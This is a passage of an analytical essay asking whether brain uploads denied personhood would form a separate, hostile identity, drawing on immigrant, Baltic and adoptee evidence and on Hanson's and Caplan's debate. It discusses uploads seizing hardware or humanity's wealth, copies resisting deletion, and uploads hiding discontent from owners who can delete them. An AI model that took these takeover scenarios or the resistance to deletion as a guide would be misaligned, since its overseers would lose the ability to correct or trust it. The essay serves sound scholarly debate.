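|---|---|---|---|---|
| National origin only | 17.7 | 41.3 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
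| Hyphenated American | 30.9 | 28.8 | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Broad minority label, such as "Hispanic" or "Asian" | 46.7 | 25.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Plain "American" | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Proposition 187 threatened Mexicans most, yet the Mexican pupils' use of labels containing "American" barely fell. Most of their change was from "Hispanic" or "Chicano" to "Mexican". The Filipino pupils did drop "American", and they took up "Filipino" about as fast as the Mexican pupils took up "Mexican", though the campaign was not mainly about Filipinos.

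Miami is a rough control, since nobody there voted on Proposition 187. The national labels did not gain there, which fits Rumbaut's account. But plain "American" fell from 19 per cent to under 4, a bigger drop than in San Diego, where Rumbaut found that only 3.3 per cent had used it to begin with. Pupils in Miami moved towards labels such as "Hispanic" and "Black" instead. Much of the decline in "American" must therefore come from something that happens to immigrants' children between 14 and 17, wherever they live. The campaign may have influenced which label replaced it.

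Haitians in Florida were an exception. More of them came to call themselves Haitian or Haitian-American, and Rumbaut connects this with the American intervention in Haiti in 1994, which many Haitian émigrés supported. If that is right, a national label can become more common when the government does something the people who use it like, so its wider use is not always a sign of grievance.

Little evidence suggests that the new labels meant opposition to the United States. Between the two surveys, the share of all pupils who said they had experienced discrimination rose from 54 to 62 per cent, but the share who agreed that there was no better country to live in than the United States also rose, from 60 to 72 per cent. Among Mexican pupils, the share who agreed rose from 55 to 65 per cent, and the share who preferred to speak English rose from 46 to 73 per cent.

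### Following the label

Yap (2011), in *Understanding the Association Between Perceived Discrimination, Racial Identity and Well-Being*, tested the rejection-identification model with data from the same study, including a third survey in 2001–03 that 3,613 people answered at an average age of 24. Within a single survey, people who reported discrimination considered their ethnic identity slightly more important. But discrimination reported in 1992 did not predict how important identity was in 1995, and discrimination reported in 1995 did not predict it in the third survey. The links within a single survey were about a tenth as strong as those Branscombe and colleagues found among African Americans in 1999.

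The measures were crude and would understate any real effect. The surveys recorded discrimination as yes or no, so a pupil who had heard one insult counted the same as one who heard them every day. The gap before the third survey was also at least six years. Still, a large and lasting effect should have been detectable in a sample of that size.

Other research found that people with different ties to Mexico reacted in opposite ways. Antman and Duncan (2024), in *Ethnic Identity and Anti-immigrant Sentiment*, compared Californian counties where Proposition 187 had more and less support, using the censuses of 1990 and 2000. Among American-born adults who listed only Mexican ancestry, each extra percentage point of support went with a fall of 0.095 points in the share who identified as Mexican. Support was 13.2 points higher in a county at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th, so the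 difference between them was

13.2 × 0.095 = 1.25 percentage points

from an average of about 95 per cent. Many of these people seem to have switched to another Hispanic label. Adults who listed no Mexican ancestry moved slightly the other way, by 0.04 points for each point of support. Antman and Duncan think that people whom others could recognise as Mexican had reason to keep quiet, while those with a remote connection could assert it safely.

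Monthly government surveys from 1994 and 1995 gave larger effects, some of them too large to believe. For children whose only Mexican-born grandparents were on their mother's side, Antman and Duncan estimate a rise of about 9 percentage points for each point of support. That would make a difference of 120 percentage points between the same two kinds of county, which is impossible, so the small sample must have exaggerated the effect. Antman and Duncan also had no earlier data to check whether the counties had followed similar trends before the vote. And people may change the ancestry they report as well as the identity, which would move them from one comparison group to another.

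The census results are the opposite of what Fouka found among German Americans, where the more assimilated families hid their origins and those with the strongest German ties defended theirs. They also seem to conflict with the San Diego surveys, in which pupils with Mexican parents moved towards calling themselves "Mexican". Perhaps teenagers are more willing to state such an identity on a school questionnaire than adults are on a government form. If so, a census of uploads taken after a hostile law might count fewer of them even as more were joining upload associations.

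The labels also seem to matter less as people age. Feliciano and Rumbaut (2019), in *The Evolution of Ethnic Identity From Adolescence to Middle Adulthood*, interviewed 112 of the San Diego pupils again when they were about 37. By then their labels had mostly settled, and their ethnic identity had become less important to them, especially to those born abroad. Many used "Filipino" and "Filipino-American" interchangeably, which makes the 1995 shift look even smaller.

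Some of the effect lasted. In *Not Mexican-American, but Mexican*, Tovar and Feliciano used the surveys and 21 interviews to show that hostile politics led people to identify as Mexican rather than Latino or American. But most of this generation had citizenship or could obtain it. Those born in California were already citizens, and nearly all the other San Diego respondents whom Feliciano and Rumbaut followed were naturalised. People who felt attacked used existing political institutions. Rumbaut reports record numbers of citizenship applications and voter registrations after 1994, and in 1996 a Hispanic newcomer unseated a long-serving Republican congressman in conservative Orange County.

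### Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia

The closest historical parallel for an upload is probably a citizen who suddenly becomes stateless. The Soviet Union annexed Latvia and Estonia in 1940, and many Russian speakers moved there over the next fifty years. When the two countries regained independence in 1991, they treated the Soviet period as an illegal occupation and restored citizenship only to people who had held it before the annexation and to their descendants. This excluded most Russian speakers, including many born in Riga or Tallinn. Roughly three in ten residents of each country had no citizenship there, and the Soviet Union, which had issued their passports, no longer existed.

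They kept their flats, their permanent residence and most of their jobs, but could not vote in national elections or hold many public posts. They could vote in local elections in Estonia but not in Latvia. Nobody disputed that they were the same people as before, so the parallel with Joan's upload is only partial. They had also belonged to the favoured language group of a large state, and some of their anger was probably about losing that position, which is similar to the one Joan's upload would lose.

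The political scientist David Laitin studied them in *Identity in Formation* (1998), along with Russian speakers in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Soviet documents had classed people as Russians, Ukrainians, Belarusians, Jews and so on, and these groups had had little reason to see themselves as one. Laitin found that after 1991 people began to talk about a new category, the "Russian-speaking population", that included them all. Its members were united mainly by not being Latvians or Estonians. This case gives real support to premise 4, as did that of the foreign students who drew together at an American university.

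The new category did not become very oppositional. Laitin found that Russian speakers in the Baltic states were more willing than those in Kazakhstan to have their children learn the national language. He explained the difference by what parents stood to gain, which depended on the jobs the language would open up, what their Russian-speaking friends would think, and whether the majority would accept the child. All three depend on what other families choose, so once enough parents send their children to Estonian classes, the rest may follow quickly. A shared identity can therefore form even while its members are preparing their children to assimilate into the majority.

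In 1993 the mainly Russian-speaking Estonian towns of Narva and Sillamäe held referendums on autonomy, and nearly everyone who voted was in favour. The Supreme Court ruled the votes unlawful, and the towns' leaders gave way. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and one man died in two nights of rioting. Estonia had been independent for sixteen years by then, and the immediate cause was the statue and the memory of the war rather than a citizenship rule.

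Later surveys, including the one of Russian speakers in Estonia, Finland and Norway described earlier, suggest more detachment than rebellion. Estonia's official 2011 integration survey found one group of Russian speakers who felt loyal to the state but spoke little Estonian, and another who spoke it well but were more critical of the state.

The effect of naturalisation is hard to measure. By the early 2020s the share of residents without any citizenship had fallen to about one in twenty in Estonia and one in ten in Latvia, but part of the fall came from people dying, emigrating or taking Russian citizenship. Applicants have to pass tests in the national language and the constitution, and those who naturalised were generally younger and better at the language. Neither country had close votes on applications, as Switzerland did, that could separate the effect of citizenship from these differences.

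Some people who could have applied for citizenship refused on principle, because they thought the state should have given it to them automatically. Joan's upload might say the same to an official in Idaho who offered her a form for new persons. Estonia in 2016 and Latvia in 2020 removed the need to apply for most children by making newborns citizens even if their parents were not. But in 2025 Estonia amended its constitution to end local voting by Russian and Belarusian citizens, and by stateless residents after that year's elections, so people who had voted for their town council for thirty years lost the right.

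### Names, leaders, open doors and allies

Moldova and Ukraine had large Russian-speaking populations too, and both gave citizenship to nearly all their residents in 1991. In 1992 Moldova fought a war with separatists in Transnistria, a strip of land with many Russian speakers, and has not controlled it since. Armed separatists took over parts of eastern Ukraine in 2014. The two Baltic states, which had withheld citizenship, had no war. Refusing citizenship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for violent separatism. This doesn't show that status is irrelevant, because fear about language and who would govern played a part in Moldova's conflict.

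Outside support explains the contrast better. Former Soviet troops stationed in Transnistria helped the separatists there, and Russia armed and reinforced those in Ukraine. Russian troops were also in Estonia and Latvia until 1994, but they did not fight for Narva. Having an ally nearby seems not to have been enough unless it was willing to use force.

Every group had a shared name, so having one does little to explain why the cases differ. "Russian speaker" and "Hispanic" both began largely as categories applied by outsiders, and most people who accepted them went on living quietly. Names probably make it easier to organise, but people organise for different ends. Black Americans had strong churches and political associations, and used them mostly to demand the vote and equal schools, which is the opposite of rejecting the majority's institutions. Leaders in Narva called a referendum and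 then obeyed the court that struck it down. Organised groups can also end the confrontations they start, which a scattered, leaderless group may be unable to do.

An open route to membership went with accommodation in California and, more slowly, in the Baltic states. If Fryer and Torelli are right, such a route also leads members of the group to watch one another for signs of leaving. This is unpleasant for teenagers, but the pressure is mostly inside the group and does the majority little harm. Membership also has to bring rights in practice. Black Americans had citizenship on paper from 1868, but for much of the next century Southern states kept most of them from voting.

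These comparisons can't establish which condition matters most. Each of the four conditions may be present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations, but there are only about half a dozen cases here, and they also differ in wealth, size and history. Estonia, for instance, was heading for the European Union, and many Russian speakers in Narva knew that pensions were lower across the river in Russia.

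## How far the findings carry over to uploads

Unlike the people in Narva and San Diego, uploads could have copies of themselves, live at a different speed from their neighbours, and have to persuade a registrar that they had survived their own deaths. Some of these differences make a separate, hostile upload identity more likely than the human evidence suggests, and others make it less likely. Premise 1, that refusal would be broad and lasting, depends on what biological humans decide, while the other four premises depend at least partly on what uploads are like.

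### What uploads remember, and what they signed

According to premise 2, uploads would see the refusal as unjust and aimed at their group. Joan's upload has an unusually good reason to see it that way, because she remembers being a full member of society who voted for fifty years and paid off her house. The immigrants whom Swiss voters turned down had never been Swiss, and they kept every right they already had. Joan's upload would lose things she remembers having, and people generally mind losing something more than failing to gain it.

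Joan's upload has also never been treated as inferior before. Someone who grows up in a low caste learns early what people like her can expect, and may come to think it natural. But the upload remembers seventy years in which everybody treated her as a person.

The human cases support this only in part. The German families who reacted most strongly to Ohio's language ban had lost their schools. But the Russian speakers of Latvia and Estonia lost a citizenship and mostly stayed calm, so loss does not always lead to revolt.

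The best argument against premise 2 is that Joan's upload also remembers Joan's opinions. Joan may have thought that copies of people should not vote, and she may have supported the legislator who wrote the exclusion law. People change their minds about a rule when it starts to apply to them, and an upload will find it hard to believe that she died yesterday when she remembers that day. Still, some uploads would begin with doubts about their own case.

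They may also have agreed to the terms. As *3. Uploading* points out, people who knew that uploading would make them slaves or second-class citizens would presumably refuse it, unless it was their only way to escape death. But Joan was in that situation, and many early customers would be too. The terms could be very bad. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) note that the uploads in the series *Upload* might have to do endless intellectual work under threat of deletion. A dying woman who signs such a contract has little choice, and her upload will clearly remember both signing it and having little choice.

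Copies that uploads make of themselves are a different case. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a society of uploads, argues in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they are made. An upload might, for example, accept that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Every copy would then remember having agreed a moment ago. This could work well for a copy that lasts an afternoon, but one that runs for twenty years has time to regret the agreement, just as people can regret marriages they entered freely.

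Uploads might also accept some limits on the vote as fair. Joan's upload can see why her neighbours fear a thousand extra Joans at the polls, since a thousand copies of someone else would outweigh her own vote too. No similar argument justifies taking her house. Premise 2 is therefore likely to hold for the house and the name. It is less likely to hold for the vote, as long as uploads believe copying is the real reason for the limit. An upload who has never copied herself and has offered to let inspectors check would soon stop believing this if she still couldn't vote.

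### Passing as human

Premise 3, that uploads cannot escape the category, seems almost certain in theory. An unemployed man can find a job, and a German in 1918 could rename himself Oakes, but no amount of effort or good behaviour will put Joan's upload back into a living body, because her brain has been cut into slices.

She might pass as human more successfully than most people who try to pass as members of a higher-status group. She has Joan's voice and knows the answers to the bank's security questions. Software could draw her a face for video calls. A robot body would let her walk to the shops, although people would probably see what it was. But banks have to stop criminals who use AI to imitate their customers, and a check that requires a live fingerprint or a visit in person would catch her too. How easily she could pass might then depend on anti-fraud measures that nobody designed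 with uploads in mind.

Light-skinned Black Americans who passed as white during segregation often had to stop seeing relatives whose appearance would give them away. An upload who passed as human would have the same reason to avoid other uploads, so the more uploads pass, the less likely premise 4 is to hold.

Speed could close this route. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveyed what people might owe to minds of this kind. One of the issues that Gizmodo lists in an article with quotations from Sandberg is whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can deal with the non-digital world. This could matter a lot, because Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that uploads would typically run at a thousand times human speed. If Joan's husband took ten seconds to answer a question, her upload would experience a wait of

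10 × 1,000 = 10,000 seconds

or nearly three hours. She could slow down to talk to him, but whoever owned the hardware might object to the lost work. The first uploads would not have this problem, since even human speed would take thousands of chips, and some might run slower than life. If hardware became cheap, though, uploads and biological humans could drift apart without anyone refusing anybody anything.

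Some uploads would be able to gain recognition as persons at first, but this might later become impossible. While it is possible, many uploads would probably seek recognition individually, since even a slim chance of success can make people prefer that to acting together.

### Families, clans and other uploads

Premise 4 requires a new group to have a name, members who can reach one another, and people willing to organise it. The name already exists. Contact is harder, because the first few dozen uploads might be on rival companies' servers, and the people who visited them and paid their bills would be their families. Joan's upload, for example, would spend her evenings with her husband, and it is hard to see why she would leave him for a stranger on another server just because she and the stranger both run on chips.

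Organisers might be easier to find. Muzyka remarks that anyone who can afford to be uploaded can also afford a team of lawyers to prove that the upload is a human being. The earliest customers could include people who have run companies or sat in parliaments. They would probably use that experience to get their own estates back first, and a billionaire's upload with her own data centre might have little interest in Joan's problems.

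Hanson's forecast removes the difficulty of contact, since it has uploads gathering in a few very dense cities. But it also has most of them being copies of the best few hundred humans, which raises a different question about whom they would feel close to. If ten million uploads were copies of 300 people, the average clan would have

10,000,000 / 300 ≈ 33,000 members.

Every member of Joan's clan would remember the same wedding and get angry about the same things. No human ethnic group has that much in common. Being an upload might then mean as little to them as being a mammal means to most people. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes possible conflicts among uploads, including those between competing cities, between fast and slow uploads, and between rich and poor clans.

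Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers an extreme form of clan loyalty. A company could save an upload at the moment when she works best, copy her for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This would be very productive, but only if the copies did not resist deletion. Some people would accept deletion because they think they survive as long as someone with their memories and character does. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country. Shulman argues that competition would favour such people, and that groups of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, which he calls superorganisms, could come to dominate an unregulated market. Loyalty within these groups would also strengthen itself, since an upload who cares equally about two of her copies will want them to care equally about each other.

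Resetting uploads in this way would affect how grievances build up. The effects of repeated refusals can accumulate only if each lasts until the next, and a copy restarted each morning from the same saved state has no memory of yesterday's refusal. But if the saved state already contains a grudge, every copy starts with it and time never softens it. Shulman points out that saved states could be used to staff an army whose members all think alike. A superorganism could regard a war that killed 90 per cent of its members as no worse than its everyday deletions, whereas an ordinary population would dread such a war. Strong loyalty to one's own copies therefore makes a broad movement of uploads less likely, but an angry clan would be more dangerous than an angry human group of the same size.

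Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow very large. He argues that human organisations manage to enforce shared values in a team or a firm, but much less in a nation. Copies who adapt to different jobs would also come to want different things, and a company that kept resetting them would lose what they had learned. He seems right that size would be limited, but clans of thousands would still be possible.

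Whoever owns the hardware could also prevent uploads from organising. One reader commenting on *3. Uploading* suggested that troublemakers could just be powered down, or copied less often. An employer facing a strike could make more copies of a worker who dislikes unions. No employer of humans has been able to copy workers, so the history of labour movements probably overstates what owned uploads could achieve.

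### Insisting on being human

Premise 5 is that a stronger upload identity would come with a weaker human identity, or with hostility. But uploads fighting for recognition of continuity would have a special reason to hold on to their human identity, because their legal case would depend on it. Joan's upload cannot claim Joan's house as its owner without claiming to be Joan, whereas an immigrant can sue an employer for discrimination without claiming to have been born in the country. Her lawyer would have her describe her childhood under oath, and her husband would testify about their marriage. Each step would commit her more publicly to being human, much as the Stanford students insisted they were American when an experimenter doubted it.

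This could last as long as she thinks she might win. An upload who has lost every appeal might lose interest in being human, much as some Ingrian Finns seem to have felt less Finnish after meeting discrimination in Finland. Her life would also become less like a human one. She might never be hungry again, and might see a copy of herself deleted. Such experiences could make her feel less human even if everyone treated her well.

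Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in the economics department at George Mason University, predicts in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that a few generations of uploads with human psychology would be enough to produce "a radically separate identity and social network". This would set up an ugly and possibly genocidal conflict, because uploads would vastly outnumber biological humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy.

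In this argument, uploads come to see themselves as a separate people because they are fast and numerous, not because they are denied rights. If Caplan is right, granting uploads personhood would not be enough to prevent the conflict. But the word "generations" may be misleading, because the grandchildren of immigrants do not remember the old country, while the thousandth copy from Joan's first scan would remember her childhood as well as the first copy did. New uploads would keep starting out with only human memories unless companies preferred to copy those with long experience as uploads. In that case, human life would gradually become a small part of what uploads remembered.

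### Retirees and their savings

Hanson bases his hope for biological humans on a comparison with retirees. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson observes that workers today do not kill retired people and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order on which everybody relies, and partly because workers have many direct ties to retired people. Uploads might spare biological humans for the same reasons, if they relied on the same institutions and kept close ties with them.

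Refusing uploads legal personhood would weaken both restraints. An upload who can't own anything or go to court has no stake in the courts or the banks. Denying that she is Joan legally makes her husband a widower and her son a stranger, which weakens the ties that might have held her back. Hanson's reason for hope is therefore also a reason to worry about refusing uploads personhood, even if they never form a shared identity.

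Caplan replies that even a small risk adds up when uploads live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, he calculates, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent. That requires about a hundred generations:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, a calendar year would contain only forty:

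1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

The 0.5 per cent figure is also invented, and uploads would not decide in each generation whether to rob everyone. Caplan is still right that fast uploads could go through many crises before a human parliament finished debating the first one.

Hanson answered that readers should take "a reasonable hope" to mean much less than a guarantee (Econlib, 2016). After the two men debated in October 2016, he commented on another post that he had meant to put the chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent at most (Econlib, 2016). Even this optimistic estimate is not very reassuring, but neither man's figures come from data on how people respond to exclusion.

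In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger depends on computer security. Brain emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Someone who steals an upload's computing time takes away her means of thinking, a threat with no human equivalent. An upload who could own her processors and defend them in court would have a reason to support the law. Without those rights, she might try to seize hardware before somebody else seized hers, even if she felt warmly towards humanity.

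### Choosing only the willing

Caplan does not expect a war, because he thinks uploads would be too docile to start one. This is the most serious objection to the hypothesis, since resentment cannot build up in people chosen for their lack of it.

In a short post, Caplan argues that most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not either. Biological humans would control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and could choose to enslave them. Slaveholders in the past had trouble working out how much each slave could do, which sometimes made it worth offering rewards. An upload's owner could run a few dozen copies under extreme pressure, see what they achieved, and demand as much from all the others. Owners would also breed uploads for docility, as farmers do with animals, so they would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion. *Robin's Turing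 Test* adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend anything on frightening them, which Caplan says is why slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers".

Hanson's earlier paper *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gives a gentler version of the same idea. It argues that cheap copying would make evolution act on human values again, so that most uploads would come to value life even when it is hard or short. Such uploads would have less to complain about, but they might still want the vote, since somebody can be glad to exist and still object to how others treat her.

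Hanson rejects the claim that the best workers would be docile. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that companies would copy the most productive people they could find, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. None of the dozens of articles he had used on what makes workers productive recommended robot-like temperaments or torture. Caplan answered that those studies concern workers who are free to quit, and gave the counterexample of the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and worked very hard. Hanson's evidence is better for jobs that need initiative, since one weapons project shows only that frightened people can sometimes do brilliant work. But he is wrong to treat productivity and docility as opposites, because some brilliant people care about their work but very little about their status.

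His other reply is harder to answer. The first scans will destroy the brain, so, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, the first people scanned will either regard uploads as human and expect decent treatment, or die against their will. Neither group would make contented slaves. Joan belongs to the first group. The company scanned her because she was dying and could pay, not because she was docile. Later uploads might be selected for their willingness to work, but the ones who would meet the first refusals would not be.

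Selection would also produce odd results where it was almost perfect. Suppose that only one original in a thousand secretly resented biological humans. Among a million uploads from a million different originals, about a thousand would be resentful. If the million uploads were instead equal numbers of copies of 300 people, the chance that at least one of the 300 was resentful would be

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

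Selection would therefore make resentment rarer, but copying means that many uploads would share it if it occurred. In roughly three cases out of four, nobody would be resentful. In the fourth, there would be at least 3,300 resentful uploads with the same grievance and way of thinking, who would find it easy to trust one another.

Even a few resentful uploads could matter. *3. Uploading* argues, in a reply to a reader, that an advanced society cannot tolerate even a few very disaffected people with the skill to do massive damage. Testing could catch some of them. Shulman suggests staged situations and direct inspection of the running emulation, which would reveal far more than an employer can learn from an interview. But tests show how an upload feels now, and a contented servant may come to want freedom later, as people change their values when they see how others live. Slave breakers did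 not always succeed either. In 1834 a Maryland slaveholder sent the sixteen-year-old Frederick Douglass to the breaker Edward Covey. Douglass eventually fought back, escaped in 1838 and became the country's best-known Black abolitionist. Unlike Covey, an upload's owner could delete a defiant copy and try again with another.

On balance, selection could keep resentment low among uploads that companies made for work, at least for a while. There is much less reason to expect this among people who had themselves scanned to go on living.

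### The same Joan, without a vote

Suppose Joan's upload wakes up under a law that accepts her as Joan. She keeps her name, her marriage and the house, and her son has to wait for his inheritance. But the state has removed her from the electoral roll because she could copy herself.

The refused Swiss applicants are the best guide here, because they too were secure in daily life but couldn't vote. They showed no lasting distrust of the authorities, but they were less engaged in politics than successful applicants and more likely to feel that they belonged to a group that suffers discrimination. Citizenship reduced that feeling by 28 percentage points. If this was entirely due to the vote, 28 more uploads in every hundred would feel this way under a law like this than if they could vote. The true figure could be lower, because citizenship gave successful applicants more than the vote.

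It could also be higher, because Joan's upload once had the vote and lost it. Until 2024, British citizens lost their vote in general elections after fifteen years abroad, although they kept their passports and property. Harry Shindler, a war veteran who had settled in Italy, fought the rule in the courts and in Parliament until shortly before he died at 101. He wanted to take part in British politics, and his campaign was not anti-British.

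Joan's upload would probably go on living as Joan, complain about being unable to vote, and gradually pay less attention to politics. She would have little reason to see herself as one of a separate people. This prediction is fairly secure for the first ten or fifteen years, since the best natural experiment and the surveys both support it. It is less secure after that, because people who cannot vote find it hard to protect their other rights. A legislature that needed money might put a special tax on uploads, and no member would lose a seat over it. The regime could gradually become much harsher without anyone having planned it.

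### A new citizen with a vote

Suppose the law makes the upload a full citizen but declares Joan dead. This is close to Muzyka's proposal to treat the upload as Joan's adult child. The upload gets a new first name, a new identity number and a polling card. The house goes to the son, and Joan's husband may marry the upload if they both wish.

A fresh start seems generous, and some uploads would prefer it. Under Muzyka's alternative, an upload who counts as the original keeps her debts as well as her fortune, so someone who died bankrupt might prefer to start again. So might the members of a large clan of copies, since they can't all be married to the same man. Joan's upload is the only copy of her and still wears her wedding ring, so she would probably hate it.

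The experiments on identity denial suggest that the upload would at first insist on being Joan. She would sign letters with the old name, tell strangers about her pupils and quarrel with her son. Those experiments were small and each denial lasted only seconds, but the reaction fits common sense, so we can be moderately confident in this prediction. We can do little more than guess how she would act after ten years of failing to convince people. Evidence from the Ingrian Finns weakly suggests that she might come to feel less human.

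American adoptees are another useful comparison. For much of the twentieth century, most states sealed an adopted child's original birth certificate and issued a new one with the adoptive parents' names. Many adoptees grew up with full civil rights but no legal access to their original certificates. In 1996 a group of adoptee activists founded an organisation called Bastard Nation, reclaiming an insult as its name. Two years later Oregon's voters approved a measure that opened the original certificates to adult adoptees. These activists had a group identity based on what the law had done to them, but they used the ballot to gain access to their records and did not want to stop being American.

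Uploads who were new citizens might do the same. The state would have supplied much of what premise 4 requires, including an official category, a register of everyone in it and a grievance they could all recognise. It would also have given them votes. This regime seems the most likely of the three to produce a distinct upload identity. There is much less reason to expect hatred of biological humans, because Joan's upload has neighbours who treat her as a fellow citizen, and her worst quarrel is with her own family. Her anger could be stronger than an adoptee's, though, because she remembers all of the past she lost, and adoptees usually cannot remember theirs.

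### Refused everything

Under the third law she is software. Her owner keeps what she earns and can delete her. No bank, court or church will deal with her, and the law describes her as incapable of feeling anything.

The experiments on pervasive discrimination and on dehumanisation both suggest that she would be miserable and angry. One can be confident of this because her treatment would be far worse than anything allowed in an ethical experiment. Sandberg advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. Under that rule, a legislature would need good evidence that she feels nothing before it could pass this law.

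Hostility is also likely, though less certain. She would depend on her owner for every second of thought, and people who are that dependent often suppress their anger or direct it at whoever is nearest. Her husband might also still visit, and his loyalty could make it harder for her to hate all biological humans.

Whether she would join a separate people depends mostly on her owner. If he keeps her isolated, she may stop caring about humanity without coming to care about any other group. If he houses her with thousands of other uploads, they would share a workplace, a status and probably an enemy. People in bondage have built strong communities under such conditions. But Douglass, who had every reason to reject the country that enslaved him, spent much of his life demanding that it recognise Black Americans as citizens and let them vote, and many other Black Americans demanded the same. A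 separate upload identity under this law is quite possible, and it might well be organised around seeking admission to human society. An identity that rejected human society altogether is less likely, though the human record gives no good way to estimate the probability.

If an upload's owner can read her answers and delete her, no one could find out whether she is happy by asking her, because she has every reason to say that she is.
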